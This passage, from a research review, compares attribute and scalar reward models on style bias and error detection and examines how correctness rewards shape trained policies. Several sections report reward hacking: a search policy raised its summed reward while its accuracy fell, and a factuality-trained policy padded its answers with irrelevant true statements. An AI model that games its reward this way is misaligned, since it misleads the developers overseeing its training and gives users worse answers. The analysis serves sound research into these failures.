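Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is the larger of NVIDIA's two HelpSteer2 reward models. The table compares it with two smaller attribute models, both called URM, and two scalar models:

| Reward model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Attribute | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Attribute | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
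| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3-8B | Attribute | 80.2 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 67.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Scalar | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |

The top three models have almost identical averages, but between the easy and hard comparisons, Skywork's accuracy fell by 42.4 points, URM's by 31.0 and Nemotron's by 24.9. Nemotron is more than 40 times the size of the other two and was trained on different data, so its lead over Skywork on hard comparisons is weak evidence about whether attribute heads help.

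The URM models allow a closer comparison. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained them on the HelpSteer2 ratings. For each attribute, URM predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $e^{\sigma}$, instead of a single number. During training it draws a rating from this distribution and pays a penalty equal to the squared gap between that and the human rating $R$. On average, this penalty is

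$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \alpha e^{\sigma} - R)^2\big] = (\mu - R)^2 + e^{2\sigma}, \qquad \alpha \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The first term is the ordinary regression loss, so the mean learns from the same signal as a plain attribute head. A weighted sum then combines the attributes into one reward.

Lou and colleagues started the Llama 3.1 version of URM from Skywork-Reward and the Llama 3 version from FsfairX. Both starting models are in the table, and each is a scalar model of the same size as the URM trained from it. The Llama 3.1 version scored 5.0 points lower than Skywork-Reward on easy comparisons and 1.5 lower on normal ones, but 6.4 higher on hard ones. The Llama 3 version scored 6.3 points lower than FsfairX on easy comparisons and 1.4 lower on normal ones, but 8.2 higher on hard ones. Attribute training made both models less sensitive to style, but neither got better at finding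 errors when the styles matched.

It is still unclear whether the heads or the extra training data caused this. FsfairX had not been trained on HelpSteer2 before. Skywork had, but only as part of a larger mixture, so a final round of training on HelpSteer2 alone could have changed its preferences regardless of the output layer. Giving a scalar head the same extra training would have shown which was responsible. Lou and colleagues did test a plain attribute head, which does not predict a spread, on RewardBench. Starting from FsfairX, it raised the score from 84.4 to 88.3, while URM's head raised it to 89.9. Starting from Skywork, the plain head lowered the score from 92.5 to 92.0, while URM's head raised it to 92.9.

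The hard scores also look better than they should because they include safety, where the right answer is easy to recognize. They differ sharply by domain:

| Hard accuracy | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 52.1 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 80.9 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.0 | 37.0 | 89.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 93.4 |

In chat, maths and code, where a wrong answer contains a factual or logical error, Nemotron averaged 47.9% accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. That was the highest of the three models and far above Skywork's 31.0%, but slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

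Other attribute models in the same tests show that the design doesn't guarantee good performance. A 13-billion-parameter SteerLM reward model fell from 73.8 on easy comparisons to 34.8 on hard ones, nearly as large a drop as Skywork's. A 7-billion-parameter attribute model from an earlier project by ArmoRM's developers scored 56.3, 60.8 and 59.2. Style hardly affected it on average, but it was bad at finding errors. OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model whose developers had added training data to counter common biases, scored 50.2 on hard comparisons, close to the 51.5 of URM-LLaMa-3-8B.

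### Nemotron's correctness score on its own

All these accuracies come from the final reward, in which other attributes can outweigh correctness. Liu and colleagues also plotted two of Nemotron's individual ratings, predicted correctness and verbosity, for concise and detailed answers. If these ratings measured what their names suggest, right answers would score higher on correctness than wrong ones at either length, and detailed answers would score higher on verbosity whether right or wrong.

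The scores from Nemotron's correctness head clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain, where the two answers differ obviously in whether they refuse a request. In maths and code, where a correctness score is most needed, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so they were a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

The plot alone can't establish why, because it pools answers to different prompts. A right answer to a difficult problem could score below a wrong answer to a simple one, even if the head ranked every pair correctly. But Nemotron's reward also did poorly within pairs. When both answers had the same style, it scored the right one higher only 60.2% of the time in maths and 60.5% in code. This suggests that the main problem in those domains was a failure to detect errors, which correcting for style can't fix.

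The Schrödinger's cat prompt shows how little an error can change a reward. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a concise, correct answer a reward of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's reward by 0.19, to 4.66.

Liu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs. They also give only the total reward, so readers can't tell whether the correctness head overrated the longer answer or another attribute outweighed the error.

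### Scalar models have caught up

Since 2024, scalar models without attribute heads have beaten these results. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scalar models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, scored 55.0 in chat, 62.5 in maths and 51.9 in code. It beat Nemotron in all three with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Its developers had selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, partly to remove the bias towards length and formatting. The scores are still low, since guessing gives 50, but they show that better comparison data can help at least as much as attribute ratings.

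Reweighting existing data can also improve hard accuracy. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter scalar model on a public set of comparisons and estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's losses on RM-Bench. They used these estimates to reweight the pairs, aiming to raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy, and trained the model again. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6, while easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6 and normal accuracy from 70.6 to 69.1.

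That hard score matches Nemotron's, but the researchers had used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the benchmark is no longer an independent test. On RewardBench 2, which they held out, accuracy fell slightly, from 77.4 to 76.0. Using separate targets for each domain raised the overall RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing ones from other benchmarks, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six groups, including factuality, maths and following precise instructions. Except in a group about ties, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B,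 led the leaderboard when Fein and colleagues ran their 2026 bias tests. RewardBench 2 is a harder test of overall accuracy, but it doesn't present the same answer in several styles, so it can't replace RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

Hard accuracy alone can mislead, because a reward model that scores long answers lower will do well on hard comparisons for the wrong reason. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that Liu and colleagues also tested as a reward model, scored 69.4 on hard comparisons but only 57.5 on easy ones.

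Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise length, which is an overcorrection of the same kind. They took right answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words. The reward models then scored both versions against the same wrong answer, which averaged 184 words. Padding doesn't make a solution wrong, so both versions should score above the wrong answer equally often, but with these models the long version did so less often.

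### Confidence and other biases outside RM-Bench

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so it doesn't compare a hedged right answer with a confident wrong one. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most errors when the wording was assertive, and a good score on RM-Bench doesn't show whether a correctness head has learned the same weakness.

Scalar reward models do badly when the right answer is plain and the wrong one is polished. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues ran a subtler test with questions about law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single fault while keeping the length and structure almost the same. For one group of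 questions, GPT-5-mini removed necessary caveats. FsfairX preferred the answer with its caveats intact in only 40% of these pairs, and another scalar model did so in 21%.

FsfairX's result matters for attribute models because ArmoRM uses FsfairX's hidden states. In Nadaf's small tests, ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident wording, and it has no confidence objective that developers could subtract as they did with verbosity. Its honesty and truthfulness heads might penalize false certainty. Nobody has tested ArmoRM on a large set of such pairs, but the FsfairX results suggest that researchers should.

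The broadest audit to include ArmoRM, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, looked at social judgement instead and compared ArmoRM in depth with four other reward models. ArmoRM's separate objectives for safety and honesty gave it no consistent advantage. It chose the safe answer over the unsafe one 84.8% of the time, against 92.2% for the scalar Skywork 8B model. It was slightly behind in choosing actions that followed social norms (89.8% against 91.3%) and slightly ahead on questions about ethics (73.8% against 71.8%). Its lowest safety score, 76.4%, was on prompts about discrimination.

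The same audit gives another reason to distrust overall scores. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on tasks with a labelled right answer, but −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. A model can improve on the benchmark while a bias the benchmark doesn't measure stays the same or gets worse.

### Correctness and style inside the model

Attribute heads share a hidden state, so researchers have looked at whether that state keeps correctness and style apart. Let $w_c$ be the weights of the correctness head, and suppose that rewriting an answer in a more elaborate style, without changing its facts, moves the hidden state from $h$ to $h + \delta$. The correctness rating then changes by

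$$w_c \cdot (h + \delta) - w_c \cdot h = w_c \cdot \delta.$$

When a change in style shifts the hidden state by $\delta$, the correctness rating stays the same only if the correctness head's weight vector, $w_c$, is at right angles to $\delta$. A verbosity head whose weights point in a different direction from $w_c$ doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the hidden state has just two numbers, and the verbosity head reads the first while the correctness head reads the second. If the new style changes the state by (2, 0.5), the verbosity rating rises by 2, but the correctness rating also rises by 0.5.

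Nadaf found that the internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity overlap more in the scalar Skywork model than in ArmoRM. The lowest cosine similarity between any two directions was at least 0.53 in Skywork and 0.34 in ArmoRM. He also listed the ten parts of each network that contributed most to the reward for each quality. Any two qualities shared at least nine of these ten parts in Skywork and between six and eight in ArmoRM. Both results suggest that ArmoRM keeps the qualities somewhat more distinct, even though its hidden states come from a scalar model.

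But a part's direct contribution to the reward poorly predicted its influence. Nadaf swapped the activity of individual parts between the better and worse answers in a pair and measured the effect on the reward. These effects had almost no correlation with the direct contributions in ArmoRM (−0.03 on average) and a negative correlation in Skywork (−0.26). He did this for only one pair per quality. His analysis also treats ArmoRM's reward as the average of its 19 heads and ignores the gate, so it doesn't show whether the correctness head alone responds to style.

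Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, removed a reward model's internal signals for one aspect of style, formatting, to see what changed. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers that were identical except for Markdown, found the ten features that reacted most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

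Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, including URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. Most of the features that reacted to formatting were in the early layers (1 to 3), and they transferred from one model to another. Information about formatting therefore reaches every attribute head. Training can teach a correctness head to ignore it, but giving correctness its own output layer doesn't keep it out.

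Removing style signals from a scalar model has much the same effect as training an attribute model from a scalar parent. These are the changes in accuracy on RM-Bench, in percentage points, with the figures for the formatting edit as Wang and colleagues quote them in *Patterning in Practice*:

| Change | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B to URM, Llama 3.1 | −5.0 | −1.5 | +6.4 |
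| FsfairX to URM, Llama 3 | −6.3 | −1.4 | +8.2 |
| Formatting features removed from a scalar Tulu 3 8B model | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| Scalar Gemma 2 9B model retrained on reweighted data | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |

In each case, the reward model lost accuracy where style had helped it and gained accuracy where style had misled it, while its normal accuracy barely changed. If attribute training had taught URM to recognize errors, its normal accuracy should have risen. On this evidence, the benefit of attribute training was a weaker preference for elaborate answers, which developers can also get from a scalar model.

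Some preferences are harder to remove than formatting. Fein and colleagues compared hidden states for answers with and without a given feature, took the average difference as the feature's direction, and deleted that direction from the hidden state. This worked for length and hedged wording. After the edit, reward models still preferred direct wording when they had ranked a right answer above a wrong one, but preferred the hedged version when they had ranked the pair wrongly, so the edit had left some information about whether the model could answer the question. The same method did little to reduce sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models, which suggests that neither corresponds to a single direction.

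Liu and colleagues, in *HARVE*, edited the output layer instead. For each kind of fault, they collected pairs in which the reward model preferred the faulty answer and averaged the difference between the two hidden states. With a single such direction $v$, scaled to length 1, the edit to the reward weights $w$ is

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot v)\,v.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, moving the hidden state along $v$ no longer affects the reward. For each of their eight scalar models, they removed the directions for the three or four kinds of legal fault on which that model did worst. On those faults, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the sound answer rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points.

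A separate experiment tested how much of this came from style. It estimated a style direction from the difference between long and short answers, which also captured how elaborate the wording was. The fault directions overlapped with this style direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40. Removing the complete fault directions raised accuracy by 16.7 points. Removing only the style direction changed accuracy by −0.8 points on average, ranging from −15.4 to +8.6 across models. Removing only the part of the fault directions unrelated to style raised accuracy by 5.3 points. The reward models responded to a combination of style and substance that neither partial edit could remove alone.

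ArmoRM's verbosity correction is the same kind of edit. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the verbosity rating from the correctness rating gives $(w_c - \lambda w_v)\cdot h$, where $w_v$ is the verbosity head. This is equivalent to changing the correctness head's weights along one style direction. The experiments in *HARVE* covered only scalar models and other faults, but they give little reason to expect that subtracting verbosity would make a correctness head reliable on persuasive mistakes.

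## Evidence from trained policies: scores on factual tasks

A correctness head that misses many errors could still make a policy more accurate if it catches enough of them during training. To test this, researchers have to train policies and measure their accuracy independently of the reward.

### One reward model, three ways of training

The closest early test comes from HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 100,000 conversations, most written by other language models. They then trained this model further with PPO or DPO. For SteerLM, they used the same conversations labeled with predicted ratings.

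The test of correctness was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version used, the policy gets four or five ready-made answers to each question instead of writing its own. Its score is the share of the probability it assigns to those answers that goes to the true ones. If the true answers get a probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.02, the score is 0.6. The test of helpfulness was MT Bench, which has 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to maths. GPT-4 marks the policy's answers out of 10.

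| Policy | TruthfulQA | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.6025 | 7.96 |
| PPO on goodness scores | 0.5629 | 8.13 |
| DPO on human helpfulness ratings | 0.6321 | 8.04 |
| The same DPO model after a second round on goodness scores | 0.6328 | 8.09 |
| SteerLM | 0.5919 | 8.17 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 0.5913 | 8.28 |

After PPO, GPT-4 rated the policy as more helpful, but the policy scored lower on TruthfulQA. Scoring correctness separately is supposed to prevent this, and correctness had the largest weight in the goodness score.

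Nearly all of the improvement in TruthfulQA under DPO came from the first round, which used no reward model. For that round, the team took 7,221 pairs of answers from the dataset and preferred whichever one people had rated more helpful. A round based on the same goodness score then added only 0.0007. The one clear gain in truthfulness therefore came from a single overall rating. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to the close correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings.

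They suspect that the TruthfulQA score fell under PPO because the HelpSteer2 prompts include few multiple-choice questions. The policy could then get worse at that format without losing any reward. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the first round of DPO also used HelpSteer2 prompts. That run had twice the learning rate and lasted up to about 395 steps, compared with 64 for PPO, yet its TruthfulQA score went up.

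DPO used fixed answers that people had rated, while under PPO the policy generated new answers that only the reward model rated. The correctness head may have overrated some of the new answers, or the policy may have gained more reward from helpfulness than it lost on correctness. The average correctness rating over the PPO run would help distinguish these explanations, but the team doesn't report it alongside the benchmark scores.

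TruthfulQA is an independent measure of correctness because its answer key doesn't depend on the reward model, but it is a narrow one. It measures the probabilities that a policy assigns to ready-made answers, whereas PPO rewards the answers that the policy writes, and a change in those probabilities may not show up in its own writing. On Arena Hard, where more than half of the problems are coding questions that demand specialist knowledge, the PPO policy scored 39.9 and the supervised model 39.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The team also used MT Bench to choose which checkpoint (saved version of a policy) to keep, which favoured helpful checkpoints over truthful ones.

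The most important missing comparison is a PPO run with a scalar reward, on the same prompts and from the same starting model. Without it, we can't tell whether the correctness term made the drop smaller, made it larger or had no effect. Results from other scalar-reward runs are mixed. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested policies trained on general-purpose preference data for truthfulness and four other aspects of trustworthiness, and found that training often made these worse. Wang and colleagues cite that paper as reporting a similar loss of truthfulness. But when they used PPO with a scalar reward in the first HelpSteer paper, the TruthfulQA score rose slightly, from 0.493 to 0.504.

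### What the correctness label added to SteerLM

SteerLM 2.0 trains a policy towards answers that the reward model would rate 4 for correctness. Over the two rounds of training, the policy's MT Bench score rose from 8.17 to 8.28, while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 0.59.

SteerLM had looked much better in 2023, when Wang and colleagues reported in the first HelpSteer paper that it scored 0.561 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.493 for a model trained on the same conversations without labels. PPO and DPO on public preference data reached at most 0.504. The SteerLM conversations came from Open Assistant, whose volunteers wrote answers of very uneven quality. The HelpSteer2 team repeated the comparison with Llama 3 and got a similar gain on Open Assistant, from 0.514 to 0.571. On their newer and cleaner conversations, the score was slightly lower with labels than without, at 0.592 compared with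 0.603. The labels seem to help mainly by marking which training examples a policy should imitate, and this matters less when nearly all of the examples are good.

The 2023 paper also has the most direct test of the correctness label. Wang and colleagues trained the SteerLM policy again with one label left out at a time:

| Label left out | TruthfulQA | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5613 | 7.54 |
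| Helpfulness | 0.5754 | 7.17 |
| Correctness | 0.5474 | 6.92 |
| Coherence | 0.5381 | 7.13 |
| Complexity | 0.5374 | 7.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.5217 | 7.07 |
| All five | 0.5393 | 6.90 |

Truthfulness fell without the correctness label and rose without the helpfulness label. The team concluded that training for helpfulness alone might make a policy less correct than it could be. The policy without a correctness label also used the most advanced language of any in the table, and the team warned of answers that sound sophisticated but have little basis in fact.

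The other rows make this hard to accept. Leaving out verbosity lowered truthfulness almost three times as much as leaving out correctness did, and more than leaving out all five labels together. There is no obvious reason why a label for length should affect truthfulness so much. Each row is a single training run, and with 817 questions, the choice of questions alone could give a score a standard error of up to 0.0175. The differences between rows are less noisy than that because all the policies answered the same questions. Still, an effect of 0.014 is too small to credit to the correctness label, even though the measure is again independent of the reward model.

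### Fine-Grained RLHF scores each part of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave a policy several rewards over the course of an answer instead of one at the end. Their questions were ambiguous factual ones, and each came with passages that contained the information needed to answer it. The policy was T5-large, a small language model that they had first fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Crowdworkers read its answers and marked three kinds of error, and the team trained a separate reward model for each:

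| Reward model | Errors it looks for | What it scores | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevance, repetition, incoherence | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Factuality | Statements that are wrong or that the passages don't support | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Missing information | The whole answer | A number learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

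During PPO, each score arrives at the last token of the text it applies to. If $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th segment that reward model $k$ scores, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \text{KL penalty},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else.

The paper's example is the question of whether water boils more quickly at high altitude. The sample answer first wrongly claims that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for factuality, a total of −0.2. The second earns 0.8, and the whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. With one overall reward, the policy would learn only that the whole answer was poor, and training would penalize the correct explanation along with the mistake.

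The terms still add up, so good sentences can pay for bad ones. Suppose the policy considers adding one more relevant sentence, which has a probability $p$ of passing the factuality check. Leaving aside completeness and the KL penalty, it can expect to gain

$$0.3 + 0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.2.$$

Adding the sentence raises the expected reward whenever its chance of passing is above 20%. If it has two relevant clauses, the relevance reward doubles to 0.6, and adding it raises the reward even if it is certain to fail. The policy exploited this only slightly. Its answers to the development questions became about 5% longer.

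### Three separate rewards against one overall preference

The team compared this method with ordinary RLHF. The same crowdworkers also picked the better of two answers, which took them about as long per question as marking errors had (six minutes). The team trained a scalar reward model on these choices and ran PPO from the same starting policy. This comparison is much closer than any in the HelpSteer papers.

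On 200 test questions, crowdworkers found fewer factual errors after training with either a single scalar reward or three separate rewards, and the fewest with three. The three-reward policy's answers were more complete than the scalar policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Crowdworkers also narrowly preferred the three-reward policy's answers overall, 30.5% to 24.5%. Training with the scalar reward made irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text more common.

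In the team's automatic scoring, the share of sentences without a predicted factual error rose from 74.9% to 78.1% with the scalar reward and to 81.6% with the separate ones. The factuality reward model itself produced these figures, so they are not independent evidence. The crowdworkers' judgments don't come from the reward model, but the same people had labelled its training data, so any kind of error they tended to overlook would go undetected in both the reward and the evaluation. They did have the passages in front of them, so checking was easier for them than for most of HelpSteer2's raters.

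The separate rewards had two other advantages that have little to do with separating correctness from style. The first was that they applied to particular sentences. The team's other experiment suggests how much this helps. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, so there was only one quality to score. Scoring each sentence as it appeared, instead of the whole text at the end, lowered toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081. Attribute reward models like HelpSteer2's score only complete answers, so they would not get this benefit.

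The second was accuracy. The completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the scalar model agreed with crowdworkers' overall preferences in only 57.2%, not far above chance. Wu and colleagues argue that this favours narrow questions, since people also agreed with each other more about specific errors than about which answer was better. That seems right, but it means the scalar policy learned from an unusually weak reward model, and a better one might have closed some of the gap.

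### Removing rewards and changing their weights

Wu and colleagues then removed one reward at a time. The scores below come from their three reward models, on the development questions:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
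| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the factuality reward, predicted factuality fell from its starting value of 0.735 to 0.640. The policy answered questions without drawing on the passages and made things up. With the reward included, factuality rose to 0.825. The fall is better evidence than the rise because the policy was not being rewarded for factuality when the score fell. The fall also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's prediction that optimization degrades whatever the reward leaves out.

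This result is the clearest sign in these experiments that a separate correctness term protects accuracy, but splitting the reward is what creates the need for that protection. The relevance and completeness terms were deliberately narrow, so without the factuality term, little in the reward depended on whether the output was true. A scalar preference reward isn't split up, and it raised factuality in the main comparison.

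Weights on other qualities also affected accuracy. The team kept the weights on factuality and completeness fixed and changed only the one on relevance:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 removed most of the improvement in factuality over the score of 0.749 before training. The relevance model penalized background material, so the policy quoted less from the passages, and quotations are usually accurate. A developer seeking more concise answers would have had no reason to expect more errors. The team read 30 examples and saw the same pattern in 24 of them, which is a small independent check on scores that otherwise come from the reward models.

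Copying may also inflate the factuality score. Many of the 20 factuality-model mistakes the team examined involved sentences that rephrased the passages instead of repeating them. A policy that copies more may therefore look more accurate partly because the model misjudges fewer of its sentences.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), a later study of the same three qualities, found that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best to train on. Its T5 policies performed best with reward models of moderate accuracy. The paper reports performance as reward, so this result doesn't independently show how many facts the policies got right.

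### Rewarding accuracy alone

A policy can also become more accurate at the expense of other qualities. The easiest way to avoid errors is to say very little, since an answer with a single true statement is 100% accurate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, aimed to reward accurate long answers without encouraging policies to say less.

They didn't train a correctness head. They used VeriScore, a system that splits an answer into individual claims, searches Google for evidence on each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its reward is

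$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{the answer beats a reference answer}).$$

The first term measures precision, the share of claims with support. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from the policy before training, mainly to check that the new answer is still relevant and useful. With $\mu = 0.1$, winning this comparison adds as much reward as 10 percentage points of precision.

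The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with GRPO. These are averages over six sets of factual questions, where the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
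| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only precision made answers more accurate but less useful. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures but made the answers even less useful, because the policy padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

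The relevance term fixed most of this, raising the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% while lowering precision by only 1.6 points. The last row shows why precision shouldn't be read by itself. With a heavier weight on detail, precision was about the same as in the other runs with a relevance term, but the average answer contained 17 unsupported claims instead of 11 to 13.

Rewarding precision alone didn't produce short answers here, although the team had warned that it would. The extra 1 in the formula may be part of the reason. An answer with a single claim, which is supported, scores only 0.5 on the first term, while one with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91, so the policy has an incentive to say more. Plain precision, which lacks the extra 1, did lead to less detail. Before GRPO, the team fine-tuned the policy on whichever of ten sample answers had the highest plain precision. Precision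 rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO on pairs chosen for precision then raised precision to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, even though the team had paired answers of similar length.

Chen and colleagues made their evaluation partly independent of the reward. For the final scores, they switched from their own fast version of VeriScore to the original, which uses different language models to extract and check claims. They also replaced the small model that had judged relevance with GPT-4o. But both versions of VeriScore rely on web searches and a language model's reading of the results, so both would accept false claims that are easy to find support for online. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which the team estimated would cost about $4 per answer.

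Their tests of existing models show that a correctness reward may protect only the kind of correctness it measures. The team believes that the developers of QwQ-32B, like those of other reasoning models, focused reinforcement learning on maths and code. On the six sets of questions, QwQ-32B's precision was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without this training. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time.

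Other teams have combined accuracy with different rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supplements its factual rewards with a preference reward model to keep answers readable, a reward for correct formatting, and a penalty for excess length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for a correct final answer to the average factuality of the reasoning steps. An exact rule checks the final answer, but because the two parts are added, a response with a wrong answer can still earn reward for accurate steps.

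### An additive reward that rose as accuracy fell

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which this kind of summed reward went wrong. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its main reward was F1, which measures the word overlap between its final answer and the known answer, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. It also gained reward for grounding, meaning that words in its answer appeared in the pages it had retrieved, and lost reward for searching many times, repeating searches or making invalid tool calls.

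Around step 500, the policy gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run broke down, producing overlong outputs that were truncated. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run broke down again at step 1,416.

The correctness term compared answers with a key, so this was not a case of a learned correctness head overrating a persuasive mistake. Verma blames the sum, because the policy could collect the other rewards whether or not its answer was right, and they were easier to earn. His fix was to multiply them by a gate that depends on F1. If $A$ is the total of the four other terms, the two rewards are

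$$R_{\text{sum}} = F_1 + A, \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A.$$

The gate, $F_1\sigma(F_1)$, is 0 for an answer that shares no words with the right one, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect match. In an invented example, one answer has an F1 of 0.4 and gets 0.1 from the other terms. A second has an F1 of 0.1 but gets 0.5 from the other terms because it sticks closely to the retrieved text. The second answer scores higher under the sum, 0.6 to 0.5, but the gate reverses the order, giving the first 0.42 and the second 0.13.

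The gate also removes penalties when an answer is completely wrong. The answer scores zero whether the policy searched once or repeated the same search ten times, so the reward doesn't discourage repeated searches on questions the policy can't answer.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, and that a comparison run without it did not collapse but did worse. The size of the improvement is unclear, partly because his best policy also used a new method of limiting each training update. Two evaluations of that policy, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave different average accuracies, 30.8% and 23.1%, and he hasn't worked out why. The ungated run's early score of 26.8% lies between the two.

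The accuracy figures are independent in that they come from held-out questions and exclude grounding and search costs. But they count only exact matches, while the reward also gave credit for partial ones, so some of the fall could come from correct answers with extra words around them. Verma doesn't give the number of questions behind the 26.8% and 19.9%. He says the project first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, which leaves a margin of error of about 16 points on each.

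He also tried rewarding F1 alone. That run collapsed by about step 600, and the policy searched far more than it needed to without becoming more accurate. He thinks this happened because a single reward stops providing a training signal once the policy has learned what it can from it, while several rewards rarely plateau at the same time. In an ungated sum, though, the other rewards keep training the policy even on questions it always gets wrong. The gate removes their signal when every answer has an F1 of zero, but keeps it when the answers are at least partly right.

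Verma also tested putting the rewards on the same scale before adding them. None of the four versions he tried beat the gated reward, and two learned nothing. He argues that with equal scales, a correct answer counted no more than avoiding a repeated search.

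## Evidence from optimization runs judged by a second reward model

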